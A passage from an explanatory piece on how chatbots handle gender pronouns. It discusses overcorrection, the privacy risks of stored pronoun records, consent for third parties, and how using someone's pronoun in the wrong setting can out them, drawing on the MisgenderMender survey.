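A chatbot can also overcorrect by bringing up gender where it doesn't matter, as the models in *Unequal Voices* sometimes did. If Sam's colleague asks for a reference letter, the letter should use "xe" without explaining the pronoun. Respondents in the MisgenderMender survey wanted software to recognise when gender is irrelevant.

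### Who else can see a stored pronoun?

Memory and automatic correction need a record of people's pronouns, and that record can reveal that someone is transgender or non-binary. Respondents feared that a leak could out people or that someone could use such a database to target them. Hossain and colleagues limited their dataset to public figures who had already disclosed their gender identity. For a real service, they recommend informed consent, secure storage and the ability to opt out.

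Consent is harder to get when a chatbot stores the pronouns of someone other than the user. A user may tell a chatbot a colleague's pronouns without asking the colleague, who can't use that user's memory settings to control what the company keeps.

A chatbot can cause harm by using someone's correct pronoun in the wrong setting. Some people use a neopronoun among LGBTQ+ friends and "they" elsewhere, and one suggestion in the survey was to correct misgendering in academic citations but not in job applications. If Sam isn't out to a future employer, a chatbot that remembers "xe" and uses it in the reference letter would out Sam. The safest chatbot would ask before using a stored pronoun in a document for other people.
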